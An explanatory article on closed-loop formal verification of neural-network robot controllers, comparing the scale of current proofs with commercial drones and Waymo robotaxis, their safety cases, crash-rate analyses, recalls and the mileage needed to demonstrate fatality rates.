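# How far verified learned controllers are from fielded autonomous robots

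## What a closed-loop proof covers

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a system meets a stated requirement in every case the requirement covers, whereas testing can only sample those cases. Over the past decade researchers have begun to apply it to learned controllers, which are neural networks that turn a robot's measured or estimated state, or its raw sensor data, into commands such as a steering angle or a braking force. Learned controllers can perform very well, but Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan (2023) point out in *Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Loops* that a small change in a network's input can cause a comparatively large change in its output, and that such changes can accumulate in a feedback loop.

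Researchers can now prove that some robots steered by neural networks stay safe, but the proofs cover small mathematical models, short periods and simplified sensing. Commercial drones, delivery robots and automated vehicles work for hours among people and traffic.

### The loop and its parts

A robot under feedback control repeats one cycle. A sensor produces an observation, the controller turns the observation into a command, the robot moves, and the new situation produces a new observation. In steps of time t, the cycle is

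x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(o(t))), where o(t) = h(x(t), environment).

Here x(t) is the state, a list of variables such as positions, speeds and angles that describes the robot at time t. The function f is the plant, the mathematical model of the robot and its motion. The controller is u and the sensor is h. "Environment" means anything besides the state that affects the sensor's reading, such as lighting and weather.

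*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) studies an emergency-braking problem that illustrates each part. The state has two variables, the distance d to an obstacle in metres and the car's speed v in metres per second. Twenty times a second, the plant lowers d by 0.05v and v by 0.05 × (2.53 + 5.40u), where the braking command u lies between 0 and 1. The sensor is a front camera in a driving simulator. One network estimates the distance from the camera image, and another turns that estimate and the car's true speed into the braking command.

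A proof also needs an initial set and a requirement. The initial set is the range of starting states that the proof covers. In this case it is every distance from 0 to 60 metres combined with every speed from 0 to 30 metres per second, so a car that starts at 61 metres is not covered. The requirement is that the car stop short of the obstacle. Requirements in this field usually have two parts. The robot must never enter an unsafe set of states, and it must reach a goal set, either at a fixed time or before a deadline. Closed-loop verification proves that the controller and plant together meet the requirement from every state in the initial set and, where the model includes an environment or disturbances, under every condition in the stated range.

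### Forward reachability and its three verdicts

A simulation follows one starting state, but the initial set contains infinitely many. Forward reachability covers them all by computing the reachable set, which contains every state the loop can be in at a given time after starting anywhere in the initial set. Computing this set exactly is generally intractable, so verification tools compute an over-approximation, a simpler set that contains the whole reachable set and usually other states too.

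The tool first encloses the initial set in a simple shape, most often a box with a lower and an upper limit for each variable. It then bounds the commands that the controller can issue anywhere in the box, and uses these bounds to compute a new box that contains every possible next state of the plant. If the new box does not touch the unsafe set, the tool repeats the step from that box, until it reaches the end of the time horizon. If the requirement includes a goal, one of the boxes must also lie entirely inside the goal set. Some methods also work backward from the unsafe set, enclosing all states that could lead into it and checking that none of these is a permitted start.

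The outcome is one of three verdicts. "Verified" means that every check passed. Each box contains every state the loop can reach, so the verdict holds for the model. "Falsified" means that the tool found a specific starting state from which the loop breaks the requirement, typically by simulating many random starts. Rounding errors can make a simulation wrong, so rigorous tools confirm the violation with sets or higher-precision arithmetic. "Unknown" covers all other cases. Some box overlapped the unsafe set, but the overlap may contain only states that the robot can never reach.

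An answer of "unknown" therefore reflects the tool's precision, and results from two problems support this reading. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes an annual friendly competition in which several tools attempt the same closed-loop problems. One problem asks whether a learned controller keeps a two-link pendulum within set limits for one second. CORA returned unknown, but CROWN-Reach verified the requirement in 67 seconds by cutting the initial set into 225 pieces, and JuliaReach verified it in about 14 minutes with 72 pieces. On the braking problem, an earlier verifier divided the initial set into 10,000 cells and left 3,868 unresolved for one version of the camera model. Akinwande and colleagues resolved all of these and found 3,867 safe.

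A cell can be falsified because no controller could stop the car in time, rather than because this controller is at fault. In that same version of the braking problem, 3,464 cells are falsified, most of them for this reason. At full braking the model car loses 7.93 metres per second every second, so it needs about 57 metres to stop from 30 metres per second, and the initial set includes cars at that speed a few metres from the obstacle. Simple arithmetic shows that in a little under a third of the whole initial set, no controller could stop the car in time.

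All three verdicts also depend on how the plant model handles time. In the competition's single-pendulum problem, the network issues a command every 0.05 seconds and the motor holds it until the next one. Three tools verified the requirement with this timing. A fourth, immrax, assumes the network reacts continuously, and under that assumption Sasaki and colleagues report a starting state from which the pendulum arrives too late. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) replaces the pendulum's continuous motion with discrete time steps and lists the requirement among those that do not hold. The controller and the pendulum's physical constants were the same throughout.

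### One step by hand

Whether a tool returns "verified" or "unknown" depends heavily on how tightly it can bound the next state at each step. Suppose the state x lies between 0.9 and 1.1, the controller is u = −x, and the next state is x + 0.5u. Substituting the controller into the plant gives x − 0.5x = 0.5x, so the next state lies between 0.45 and 0.55.

Suppose a tool bounds the controller and the plant separately. The command u lies between −1.1 and −0.9, so 0.5u lies between −0.55 and −0.45. Adding this range to the range of x gives a minimum of 0.9 − 0.55 = 0.35 and a maximum of 1.1 − 0.45 = 0.65. The enclosure [0.35, 0.65] is sound because it contains the true range, but it is three times as wide. If the unsafe set begins at 0.62, the loop is safe, but the tool returns "unknown" because the enclosure overlaps the unsafe set.

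The value 0.65 comes from pairing the state 1.1 with the command −0.9, which the controller issues only at the state 0.9. The separate calculation ignores that the command changes with the state. Jafarpour and colleagues describe this as treating the controller like an adversary that can apply the worst command in its range at any state, when the controller is designed to respond helpfully to the state it is in. The next step would start from the wider box and widen it again.

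One of the two standard remedies is bound propagation, which carries linear upper and lower bounds through the network layer by layer, so that the final bounds on the command are still expressions in x. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on a widely used verifier, explains the method. The weighted sums inside a network are already linear, so precision is lost only at the nonlinear units. A ReLU, the most common kind, passes a positive input unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. If the unit's input range lies wholly on one side of zero, the unit is linear there and the bound is exact. If the range runs from a negative number l to a positive number r, the tool bounds the output from above by the straight line r(z − l)/(r − l), where z is the input, and from below by a line through the origin with a slope between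 0 and 1. For a range of −1 to 1, the upper line gives 0.5 at z = 0, where the true output is 0. The hand-worked example has no such unit, so the command stays "−x" in the calculation, the sum becomes 0.5x, and the tool recovers [0.45, 0.55].

The other remedy is to split the starting range into [0.9, 1.0] and [1.0, 1.1] and bound state and command separately in each half. Together, the two results span [0.4, 0.6], which is still twice the true width but no longer reaches the unsafe set at 0.62, so the verdict changes to verified. Splitting works with any bounding method, and a graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of pieces in parallel. However, the number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of variables split, and halving the range of each of twelve variables gives 4,096 pieces.

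The choice between keeping and discarding correlations also arises between time steps. Akinwande and colleagues distinguish concrete reachability, which encloses the states in a new box after each step and discards how they arose, from symbolic reachability, which carries linear expressions in the starting state through several steps. Their tool uses the concrete form by default because it takes less computation, and turns to the symbolic form where a check fails. But on the braking problem, symbolic analysis settled only three cells, while working backwards from the unsafe set settled 3,774. The researchers have not yet established why.

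### Proofs about networks, loops and sensors

Many of the methods above come from work on networks in isolation. A proof about a network alone establishes a relation between its inputs and outputs, for example that the braking command exceeds 0.9 whenever the estimated distance is under ten metres and the speed is over five metres per second. Tools for this kind of proof handle far larger networks than closed-loop tools do, and they have their own competition, VNN-COMP. But a bound on the braking command doesn't establish whether the car stops in time. That depends on the car's mass, its brakes, its starting speed and all the later commands, which only a closed-loop proof takes into account.

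Closed-loop proofs also differ in what they assume about sensing. Most of the literature sets h(x, environment) = x, so the controller receives the exact state. Akinwande and colleagues treat this as the special case of the general formula in which the sensor copies its input and the environment plays no role. End-to-end verification drops the assumption and includes the network that reads the sensor. No equation gives the image that a real camera produces in each state, so researchers replace the camera with a perception surrogate, a model that generates the images, and the guarantee holds for the surrogate. Some proofs combine the two approaches. For example, the braking proof covers how distance is read from an image but gives the controller the exact speed.

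Other proofs use a certificate, a function of the state whose properties imply stability or safety. They don't simulate forward in time, so they aren't limited to a fixed number of steps. A Lyapunov function is zero at the desired resting state, positive everywhere else, and smaller after every step. For the loop above, whose next state is 0.5x, the function V(x) = x² works because each step cuts it to a quarter of its value, so x approaches zero from any start. A barrier function is positive inside a safe region and zero on its edge. The proof must show that the closer the state gets to the edge, the more slowly the function can fall, so the state never crosses. Checking a certificate means proving an inequality for all states in a region, and Li and colleagues show that bound propagation and splitting can do this. The hard part is finding a function that works across the entire region,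 not only along the paths the robot takes, so researchers often train it alongside the controller.

### Four scales of distance

Four scales describe how far a proof is from a working machine. The table applies them to the braking problem and to a second problem from Akinwande and colleagues, in which a learned system must keep a taxiing aircraft on the runway.

| Scale | What to count | Emergency braking | Aircraft taxiing |
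|---|---|---|---|
| State dimension | Variables that describe the plant at one moment | 2: distance and speed | 2: offset from the centreline and heading error |
| Time horizon | Seconds and control steps | 11.9 s; 238 steps | 16 s; 320 model steps, 16 steering updates |
| Perception | Values that reach the controller, and whether the proof includes the network that reads them | 32 × 32 image plus exact speed: 1,025 values in grey, 3,073 in colour | 8 × 16 grey image: 128 values |
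| Surroundings | Other agents, conditions and disturbances that the proof allows for | One stationary obstacle; varying light and weather; no disturbance to the motion | No other traffic; small variations between images; no disturbance to the motion |

State dimension is the easiest measure to read off, but it leaves out how strongly the variables affect one another. The time horizon should be given in both seconds and controller decisions. The taxiing model advances 320 time steps, but the steering angle changes only once a second, so the network makes only 16 decisions. The braking controller makes 238 in less time. For perception, the simplest case is a controller that receives the exact state. Beyond that, both the number of pixels and how closely the surrogate resembles the real sensor matter.

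The surroundings a proof covers are hard to express as a single number, but one can list what the proof lets vary: how many other road users there are, what they may do, which winds, surfaces and lighting conditions the model includes, and how much error it allows in the plant itself. In the competition's adaptive cruise control problem, for instance, the surroundings are one car ahead that makes one prescribed braking manoeuvre.

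The size of the initial set affects the result on all four scales, because a tool can often turn unknown into verified by covering fewer starting states. Sasaki and colleagues report that, in a spacecraft-docking problem with four state variables and a 40-second horizon, simulated runs look stable but CORA's computed reachable set grows out of control. JuliaReach could not verify the full problem either, but it succeeded once its developers halved the range of starting velocities.

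## What commercial drones, delivery robots and automated vehicles run, and how their safety is argued

A research team can make a proof easier by covering fewer starting states. Commercial operators can similarly limit the places, speeds and weather in which their machines work. These limits form the operational design domain, but operators cannot control what a machine encounters within it. A robotaxi's domain can cover several hundred square kilometres of city streets at all hours, including the cyclists, roadworks and flooded underpasses.

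### What the machine can do when something goes wrong

Pavement delivery robots can stop safely more easily than drones or automated cars. A robot that cannot interpret its surroundings can usually stop and wait for a remote operator, except in the middle of a road crossing. Starship's and Serve's robots travel at between walking and running pace and navigate with cameras and other short-range sensors. Their collisions also carry little energy. A 40-kilogram robot at 6 kilometres per hour has about 56 joules of kinetic energy, while a 2,300-kilogram car at 40 miles per hour has about 370,000.

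Zipline, Wing and Amazon Prime Air fly parcels above most obstacles, so their drones' main hazards are other aircraft, the descent at the customer's address and a breakdown over people. Skydio's drones work close to structures and use cameras to steer around them. The ordinary rules of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) require the pilot of a small commercial drone to keep it in sight, and delivery companies have needed separate permission to fly beyond the pilot's sight. These companies therefore have to make much of their safety argument before the service starts. A good part of that argument concerns what the aircraft does after a fault, because a drone is not safe until it has landed.

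*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes such an argument for a drone that inspects underground mines, where there is no GPS. The drone's developers listed hazards ranging from flying too close to a wall to starting a fire or an explosion, and derived safety requirements from them. They then used laboratory experiments and a mine simulator to test whether the drone could retrace its path and land after a failure such as losing its signal.

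A car can stop too, but a stationary car in a fast lane is a hazard. The companies also disagree about how to build automated cars. Tesla relies on cameras and largely on a single network that turns images into driving commands. Waymo, Zoox, Baidu's Apollo Go and the lorry operator Aurora add radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, argues that single-network systems introduce risks because even the best models "still hallucinate". His view isn't neutral, since he is describing his competitors' approach.

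Waymo's car fleet is by far the best documented publicly. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, voluntarily publishes the miles its cars drive without a human driver. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) point out in *Rise of the machines*, a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), that other operators publish little or no mileage data and that no national rule requires them to. Without mileage, outsiders can't calculate a company's crash rate.

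### What a Waymo car runs

Waymo's cars operate at Level 4 automation, which means that they handle the whole driving task within specified conditions and nobody needs to be ready to take over. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), lidar measures the three-dimensional shape of the scene, cameras read signs and the colours of traffic lights, and radar tracks speeds and works through heavy rain, fog and dust. The computer also uses a detailed map as a reference, so it can devote its real-time processing to whatever is moving or new, such as a temporary stop sign.

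Most of the path from sensor data to driving plan is learned. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), a network called the sensor fusion encoder combines camera, lidar and radar data over time. It produces a list of objects and their attributes, along with embeddings, which are arrays of numbers that carry further information to later networks. A vision-language model, trained with Google's Gemini, interprets rare scenes. For example, it can prompt the car to turn round when a vehicle ahead is on fire, even if the lane beside it is clear. This model is too slow for real-time control, so it supplies hints, while the encoder handles immediate reactions. A network called the world decoder then predicts what other road users will do and generates trajectories for the car. Waymo first trains large "teacher" versions of these models and uses them to train smaller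 "student" versions that fit on the car's computer.

A proof about this system would have to include the surrounding traffic in the plant. The position, speed and heading of 30 nearby road users alone come to 120 state variables, compared with two in the emergency-braking problem.

Before the car follows a trajectory, a separate onboard validation layer checks it against physical limits and traffic laws. Software can compare a trajectory with a list of object positions much more easily than with raw pixels. But such a check depends on the list being right. If the encoder misses a barrier, a trajectory through it can look safe. Waymo describes the layer as AI-based and mentions reinforcement learning among its techniques, so it is not a short piece of conventional code that an engineer could read line by line.

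People also help remotely. Waymo says on its safety data hub that a car can contact a remote assistant for more information in difficult or uncommon situations, and that an outside audit found the programme in line with industry best practice. Little can be learned from public crash data about how much this help matters. Teoh and colleagues note that the federal reporting form uses the same entry for a remote person who operates the controls and one who only gives advice.

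By autumn 2026 Waymo's fleet had grown to more than 4,000 cars in 15 US cities, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*. Waymo doesn't publish a breakdown by city, but Herger (2026) reports Bloomberg's estimates in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat*: over 1,200 cars and 860 square kilometres in the San Francisco area, over 500 cars and 900 square kilometres in Phoenix, and a few dozen cars in San Antonio. Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, according to state data cited in Hubbard's (2026) *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, which adds that nearly half the miles are driven without a passenger.

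The fleet of roughly 3,800 cars drove about 50 million miles in the second quarter of 2026. That is about 145 miles per car per day, which would take about seven hours at an average of 20 miles per hour, whereas the emergency-braking proof covers 11.9 seconds.

### How Waymo argues that a release is safe

Much of the safety evidence before a release comes from simulation. Replaying a recorded drive has limited value, because the recorded traffic doesn't react when the simulated car brakes or swerves. Waymo therefore uses closed-loop simulation, in which other road users respond. Despite the similar name, this is not closed-loop verification, because even the tens of billions of simulated miles that Waymo reports are only a sample of what could happen.

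Another system, the Critic, reviews simulated and real drives and flags bad driving. Engineers turn the flagged events into training data, retrain the driving models and test them in the simulator again. Waymo builds the driving models, the simulator and the Critic from the same underlying model, so improvements to one can be used in the others, but all three may also share the same flaws. If the underlying model represents some kind of object badly, the simulator may rarely generate it and the Critic may not flag drives in which the car mishandles it. A proof that uses a perception surrogate has a similar weakness.

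Waymo also compares its software with a model of a human driver who is unimpaired and already looking at the hazard, which is a harder standard than the average driver. In another study, it reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated it, and 82% when it replaced the driver who had to respond. These results are encouraging, but they depend on how accurate the reconstructions are. Farrell and colleagues describe a robot arm for removing space debris that seemed to meet some requirements in simulation but ran into the limits of the physical equipment when its developers tested it on hardware.

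A safety case brings such evidence together. Waymo (2023) defines it as a formal way to explain, with supporting evidence, how a company determines that a vehicle is safe enough for public roads without a human driver. "Formal" here means structured and documented, not mathematically proved. Waymo's top-level claim is the "absence of unreasonable risk". The company breaks this down by type of hazard, sets acceptance criteria for each and assesses the evidence against them. It applies criteria to every new software candidate through a separate process, the safety framework, and uses the safety case to examine whether that process is adequate.

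Several standards and guidance documents give these safety arguments a common structure. UL 4600, first published in 2020, lists what the safety case for an autonomous product should address and leaves the developer to choose the evidence. ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, covers AI components in road vehicles. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has issued guidance on "learning assurance", which extends aviation software's existing documentation requirements to the data and training behind a learned component. A developer could use a closed-loop proof as evidence under any of these, alongside test results and operating data.

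In the US, a drone delivery company needs FAA approval before it begins flying. Car makers instead certify their own compliance with federal vehicle standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) acts mainly afterwards, through investigations and recalls. States can also require their own permits, as California does.

Farrell and colleagues, formal methods researchers reporting on a workshop of 30 specialists, conclude that the assurance of autonomous systems "remains unresolved". They add that academics already know techniques that could address some of the difficulties, but practitioners don't regularly use them. In one of their examples, which goes further than most, researchers verified some aspects of the closed loop of an underwater robot that follows pipes and cables, as well as the networks that interpret its sonar data. They combined this with runtime monitoring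 and a structured safety argument.

### Crash rates against human drivers

Once a fleet is on the road, its operator can compare its crashes with those of human drivers. This is difficult mainly because the two groups report crashes differently. For most of the period researchers have studied, automated-vehicle operators had to tell NHTSA about almost any contact, however slight. Human drivers leave many crashes unreported, including about a third of those that cause an injury.

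Teoh and colleagues dealt with this by reading the reports. They started with 1,692 federal records from July 2021 to December 2024, covering all Level 4 operators, and removed duplicates to reach 977 incidents. They then excluded incidents that happened away from public roads, involved a human driving the car, or were not really crashes, such as a parking-gate arm coming down on a car. For each of the remaining 736, the three researchers judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police, ignoring the cost of the car's sensors and the company name on the car. They accepted a judgement when two of the three agreed, settled the other cases by discussion, and found that only 22% of the crashes met the standard.

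Of the crashes that did, 89 involved Waymo cars, 64 of them in driverless operation, Carrier Management (2026) reports. Over about 50 million driverless miles, that gives 1.28 crashes per million miles. Smart Cities Dive gives the corresponding human figure as 4.06, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower. With only 64 crashes, some of this difference could be luck, but the 95% confidence interval for Waymo's rate runs from about 1.0 to 1.6, well below the human figure. Waymo's cars were also 91% less likely per mile to run into the back of another vehicle, and 40% less likely to have another vehicle run into them.

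Waymo's advantage over human drivers varied widely between cities. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*, it was largest in Phoenix, at 76%, compared with 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers, though the sample was small.

Waymo's own analysis covers more miles and concentrates on crashes that injure someone or set off an airbag, which people report more consistently.

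| Analysis | Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teoh and colleagues, 2021–2024 | Serious enough that a reasonable person would report it | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |
| Waymo, to December 2025 | Any reported injury | 0.71 | 3.90 | 82% lower |
| Waymo, to December 2025 | Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.28 | 1.63 | 83% lower |
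| Waymo, to December 2025 | Serious injury or death | 0.02 | 0.22 | 92% lower |

Waymo's September 2026 update raises the count to just over 270 million miles. The company reports 82% fewer injury crashes and 95% fewer crashes with serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance.

These figures depend on how Waymo builds the human benchmark. Waymo assumes that 32% of injury crashes go unreported and scales up the police figures to match. Without that correction, the human rate would fall from 3.90 to about 2.65, and Waymo's advantage from 82% to about 73%. The benchmark also gives more weight to the districts where Waymo's cars drive most, which tend to be denser and have more crashes. Teoh and colleagues used the average for the whole urban area. This may partly explain why they found only a 35% advantage in San Francisco, where Waymo reports 90% fewer injury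 crashes, although the two analyses also count different crashes.

Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes con* (2026) reports the objection that the human average includes old cars and distracted drivers, so the comparison mostly shows the value of automatic emergency braking, which any new car can have. Waymo replies that emergency braking halves the crashes in which a car runs into the one ahead, and that these are only about a quarter of all crashes. Braking alone would then remove about an eighth of the total. Waymo also cites a study with the insurer Swiss Re, based on 25 million miles, in which its cars had 90% fewer bodily-injury claims than human-driven cars of recent model years. Both replies come from the company or its partners, but the Swiss Re study addresses the objection directly, and its 90% is close to the 92% found against all cars.

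The strongest evidence therefore supports a narrow claim, that Waymo's cars have far fewer ordinary crashes than people driving on the same city streets. Both analyses exclude freeways and rely on mileage that Waymo supplies. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), IIHS president David Harkey qualified the finding with the words "on a limited scale". His researchers consider their method unsustainable because nobody can keep reading every report as fleets grow.

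### Failures that a crash rate misses

NHTSA has investigated another kind of failure, in which Waymo cars pass stopped school buses. It opened a probe in October 2025 after a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo car driving round a school bus that had its lights flashing and its stop arm out. Waymo updated its software across the fleet by 17 November and filed a recall in December. On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles, because most of the incidents it had identified happened after the update. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) notes that opening an inquiry is not a finding, and that Waymo reports no citations since March.

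Standing water led to another recall. On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40-mile-per-hour limit and slowed but didn't stop. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* reports that the recall covered 3,791 vehicles with the two latest generations of Waymo's system. Waymo immediately tightened the weather restrictions and changed the maps, which narrowed the operational design domain while the company worked on the software.

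Waymo robotaxis also drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. Waymo paused its freeway service in May 2026. In January, a Waymo car struck a nine-year-old in a school zone in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports that NHTSA is investigating that crash as well.

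A car that passes a stopped school bus without touching anyone adds nothing to the crash rate. A proof of collision avoidance would not rule this behaviour out either if it required only that the car never hit an obstacle. The proof would also need a requirement about school buses, and its perception surrogate would have to generate buses with their stop arms both in and out. The flooded road and the closed ramps raise the same difficulty. In each case the physical manoeuvre was simple, but the car needed to recognise the situation and apply the right rule.

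A serious failure can also end a programme, regardless of its average safety record. Uber's and Cruise's programmes both closed after serious failures. Teoh and colleagues note that an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in 2018, and that a Cruise vehicle later dragged a pedestrian whom another collision had thrown into its path.

### Miles without a death

Deaths are so rare that a fleet needs an enormous mileage to show anything about them. Kalra and Paddock set out the arithmetic for the RAND Corporation in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American roads then had 1.09 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles. Suppose a fleet's deaths occur independently at a constant rate of r per mile. The probability of no deaths in n miles is then

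P(no deaths) = e^(−rn).

To show with 95% confidence that the fatality rate is no higher than r per mile, the fleet must drive n miles without a death, where n is large enough that a fleet with rate r would have only a 5% chance of doing so. Setting e^(−rn) = 0.05 gives n = ln(20)/r, or about 3/r. With r = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸, n is about 275 million miles.

Waymo's fleet had driven 271.3 million miles by the end of June 2026. Earlier that year, Waymo said the fleet was driving over 4 million miles a week. At that pace, it would have passed 275 million miles in early July and reached about 350 million by late November.

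Those miles did include a death, however. *Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* describes a motorcyclist who ran into the back of a Waymo car in September 2025 and fell into the road, where an oncoming car hit and killed him, then drove away. The Waymo car may have done nothing wrong, but the national figure of 1.09 counts every death regardless of fault, so a fair comparison must include this one. With one death, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles, and with two to about 578 million. At 4 million miles a week, the fleet would reach 435 million in spring 2027.

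A fleet whose true death rate was half the national rate would still have only a 22% chance of passing the original test, which requires driving 275 million miles without a death.

The national rate is also an awkward standard for a city robotaxi service. It includes rural roads and freeways, and it divides deaths by the miles of all vehicles, including both cars in a two-car crash. A robotaxi fleet's rate includes every death in the crashes it is part of but only the fleet's own miles, so the test is stricter for the fleet than for drivers in general. Waymo has published local benchmarks for fatal crashes to use in future, but its analysis of driving through December 2025 doesn't report deaths separately, because the fleet had driven too few miles for a statistically significant result. Fewer miles are needed to compare rates of more common outcomes. Over the same 170.7 million miles, human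 drivers would have had about 38 crashes with serious injury or death, and Waymo had about three.

The calculation assumes that r stays constant, but software updates can change it. The school-bus and flood fixes both changed how the cars drive, and the fleet includes two generations of hardware. Strictly, the count should restart with each change that could affect safety. At 4 million miles a week, a single unchanged version would need 69 weeks to drive 275 million miles. Stumpf, in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, relays a report that Waymo plans a fleet five times the present size. That fleet could cover the distance in about 14 weeks, which is still a long time to leave a known fault uncorrected.

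Waymo instead pools the miles from all its releases, a common practice in vehicle safety research. The company points out that recent driving counts most because the fleet has grown so fast, and 37% of the miles to June 2026 came from the preceding six months. But the pooled record supports a claim about the newest release only if that release is no worse than the earlier ones. The evidence for that comes from simulation and other pre-release checks, so the road statistics can't replace them.

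A proof also applies to only one version of a network, so retraining invalidates it. But CROWN-Reach took 67 seconds to verify the double-pendulum controller, so a developer could rerun a proof of that size after every update.

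## Three views of the distance

Researchers disagree about whether proofs of that size will scale to commercial machines. Some expect them to, citing how much the verification tools have improved on a shared set of test problems. Others think those problems are too small for success on them to mean much for a delivery drone or a robotaxi. A third group sees no need to prove the network safe, because a simpler component can keep the machine out of danger or a long operating record can show that it is safe enough.

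### Eight editions of a competition

The optimists' main evidence comes from ARCH-COMP, the yearly competition that produced the pendulum and docking results. It does not rank the verification tools that enter. In the first edition, described in *ARCH-COMP19 Category Report* (2019), three tools attempted five problems. Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2024) calculate in *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report* that those tools verified fewer than two problems each on average. Even that average includes two cases in which one tool could not handle the original controller and received a modified one.

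| Year | Tools | Problems | Change from earlier editions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 3 | 5 | First edition |
| 2022 | 4 | 10 | Results better than in any earlier year |
| 2023 | 3 | 10 | Two of the three tools verified more than in 2022 |
| 2024 | 5 | 12 | Two new problems and three harder ones; some runs up to ten times faster |
| 2025 | 5 | 12 | One more case verified |
| 2026 | 4 | 12 | Solved cases essentially unchanged; JuliaReach two to four times faster on several problems |

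The early gains were large. *ARCH-COMP22 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2022) said that the year's results "significantly outperform those of any previous year". By 2024 NNV, which had taken part in the first edition, could settle 15 of the 23 cases in the twelve problems, verifying nine and falsifying six. In the 2026 results of Sasaki and colleagues, at least one tool has settled every case of ten problems. Only spacecraft docking and balancing a pole on a moving cart remain open over their full range of starting states.

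The tools have also become faster on unchanged problems and hardware. Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2025), in *ARCH-COMP25 category report*, describe the year's gains as slight, but some were large. They report that NNV, which splits the single-pendulum problem into 1,400 pieces, finished them in 99 seconds, down from 471 the year before, though it became slower on a few other problems. In 2026 JuliaReach's time fell from 40 minutes to 14 on the double pendulum, and from 232 seconds to 66 on a problem about steadying a cart on a spring.

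Optimists can also point to progress in training controllers that are easier to verify. One of the problems added in 2024 has two controllers for the same small robot, which must drive round an obstacle to a goal. Its designers trained one by ordinary reinforcement learning and the other on whole sets of possible states instead of single points, so that the second learned to behave similarly across each set. In 2026 CORA needed 412 seconds to verify the first controller and 2.3 seconds to verify the second. That speedup is far larger than any from recent improvements to the tools, and it suggests that developers who want a proof should plan for one when they train the network.

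Some researchers hope for more than gradual gains. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues propose that developers of powerful AI systems supply a mathematical model of the world, a specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in that model. A closed-loop proof has the same parts, with the plant model as the world model. When certainty is out of reach, the guarantee can be quantitative, such as an upper limit on the probability of harm. Tegmark and Omohundro argue in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023) that AI could do much of this work. Finding a proof may be very hard, but a short, simple program can check a finished one, so people would not have to trust the system that found it.

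If that is right, the pace of today's tools is a poor guide to the future. But even a better tool for finding proofs needs a model of the robot, and somebody has to write down how the robot moves and what its sensors report.

The recent speed-ups are also less impressive than they look. Sasaki and colleagues explain that JuliaReach's developers rewrote its libraries partly because changes to the Julia programming language had slowed the old code, so some of the gain only restores earlier speed. On the docking problem with the smaller range of starting velocities, JuliaReach took about 4 seconds in 2024 and 7 in 2026. A threefold speed-up also helps little when a tool works by splitting, because the number of pieces grows exponentially. A tool that is three times as fast can halve the range of one extra variable in the same time, but not two.

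### Small problems and tuned tools

Song, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *When Cyber-Physical Systems Meet AI*, objected to the kind of problem used to demonstrate this progress. They described the competition's 2020 set of systems as smaller and simpler than their own collection and not drawn from industry, and gave the cart and pole as an example. They blamed the methods more than the organisers, because verification scales badly and researchers therefore usually evaluate it on simple problems.

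Song and colleagues' collection has nine systems from seven fields, including a fuel controller released by Toyota, a wind turbine, a chemical reactor and an automatic parking system. All nine run in Simulink, modelling software widely used in industry, and each comes with a conventional controller, which Song and colleagues trained neural networks to replace. They tested the resulting systems by falsification and did not try to prove anything about them. In falsification, a program simulates the system, measures how close it came to breaking a requirement, and adjusts the inputs to bring it closer on the next run.

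Falsification works on larger systems than proof does, but it turned out to be unreliable. For one of the learned fuel controllers, one search algorithm found a violation in all 30 attempts, after about seven simulations each. Two other algorithms found none in 30 attempts of up to 300 simulations each. A search that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence of safety. Song and colleagues fairly complain about the size of verified systems, but their results also show why people want proofs.

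A problem can be simple by industry's standards and still too hard for the tools. The competition has grown since 2020, and one of its two new problems in 2024 was a cart and pole. No tool that gives a full proof has yet verified that problem from every permitted start. CORA's proof in 2026 covers 40% of the starting range of each of the four variables, which is about 2.6% of the starting set by volume.

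Sceptics can also cite the flat results since 2024. Sasaki and colleagues found that the set of verified, falsified and unknown cases was "essentially unchanged" among the four tools that returned in 2026. Ten of the twelve problems were settled, which left little room for gains, so the flat results do not prove that the tools have stopped improving. But two open problems were available in both years, and the tools settled neither. The networks have not grown either. None had more than a thousand neurons or five hidden layers in 2024, 2025 or 2026.

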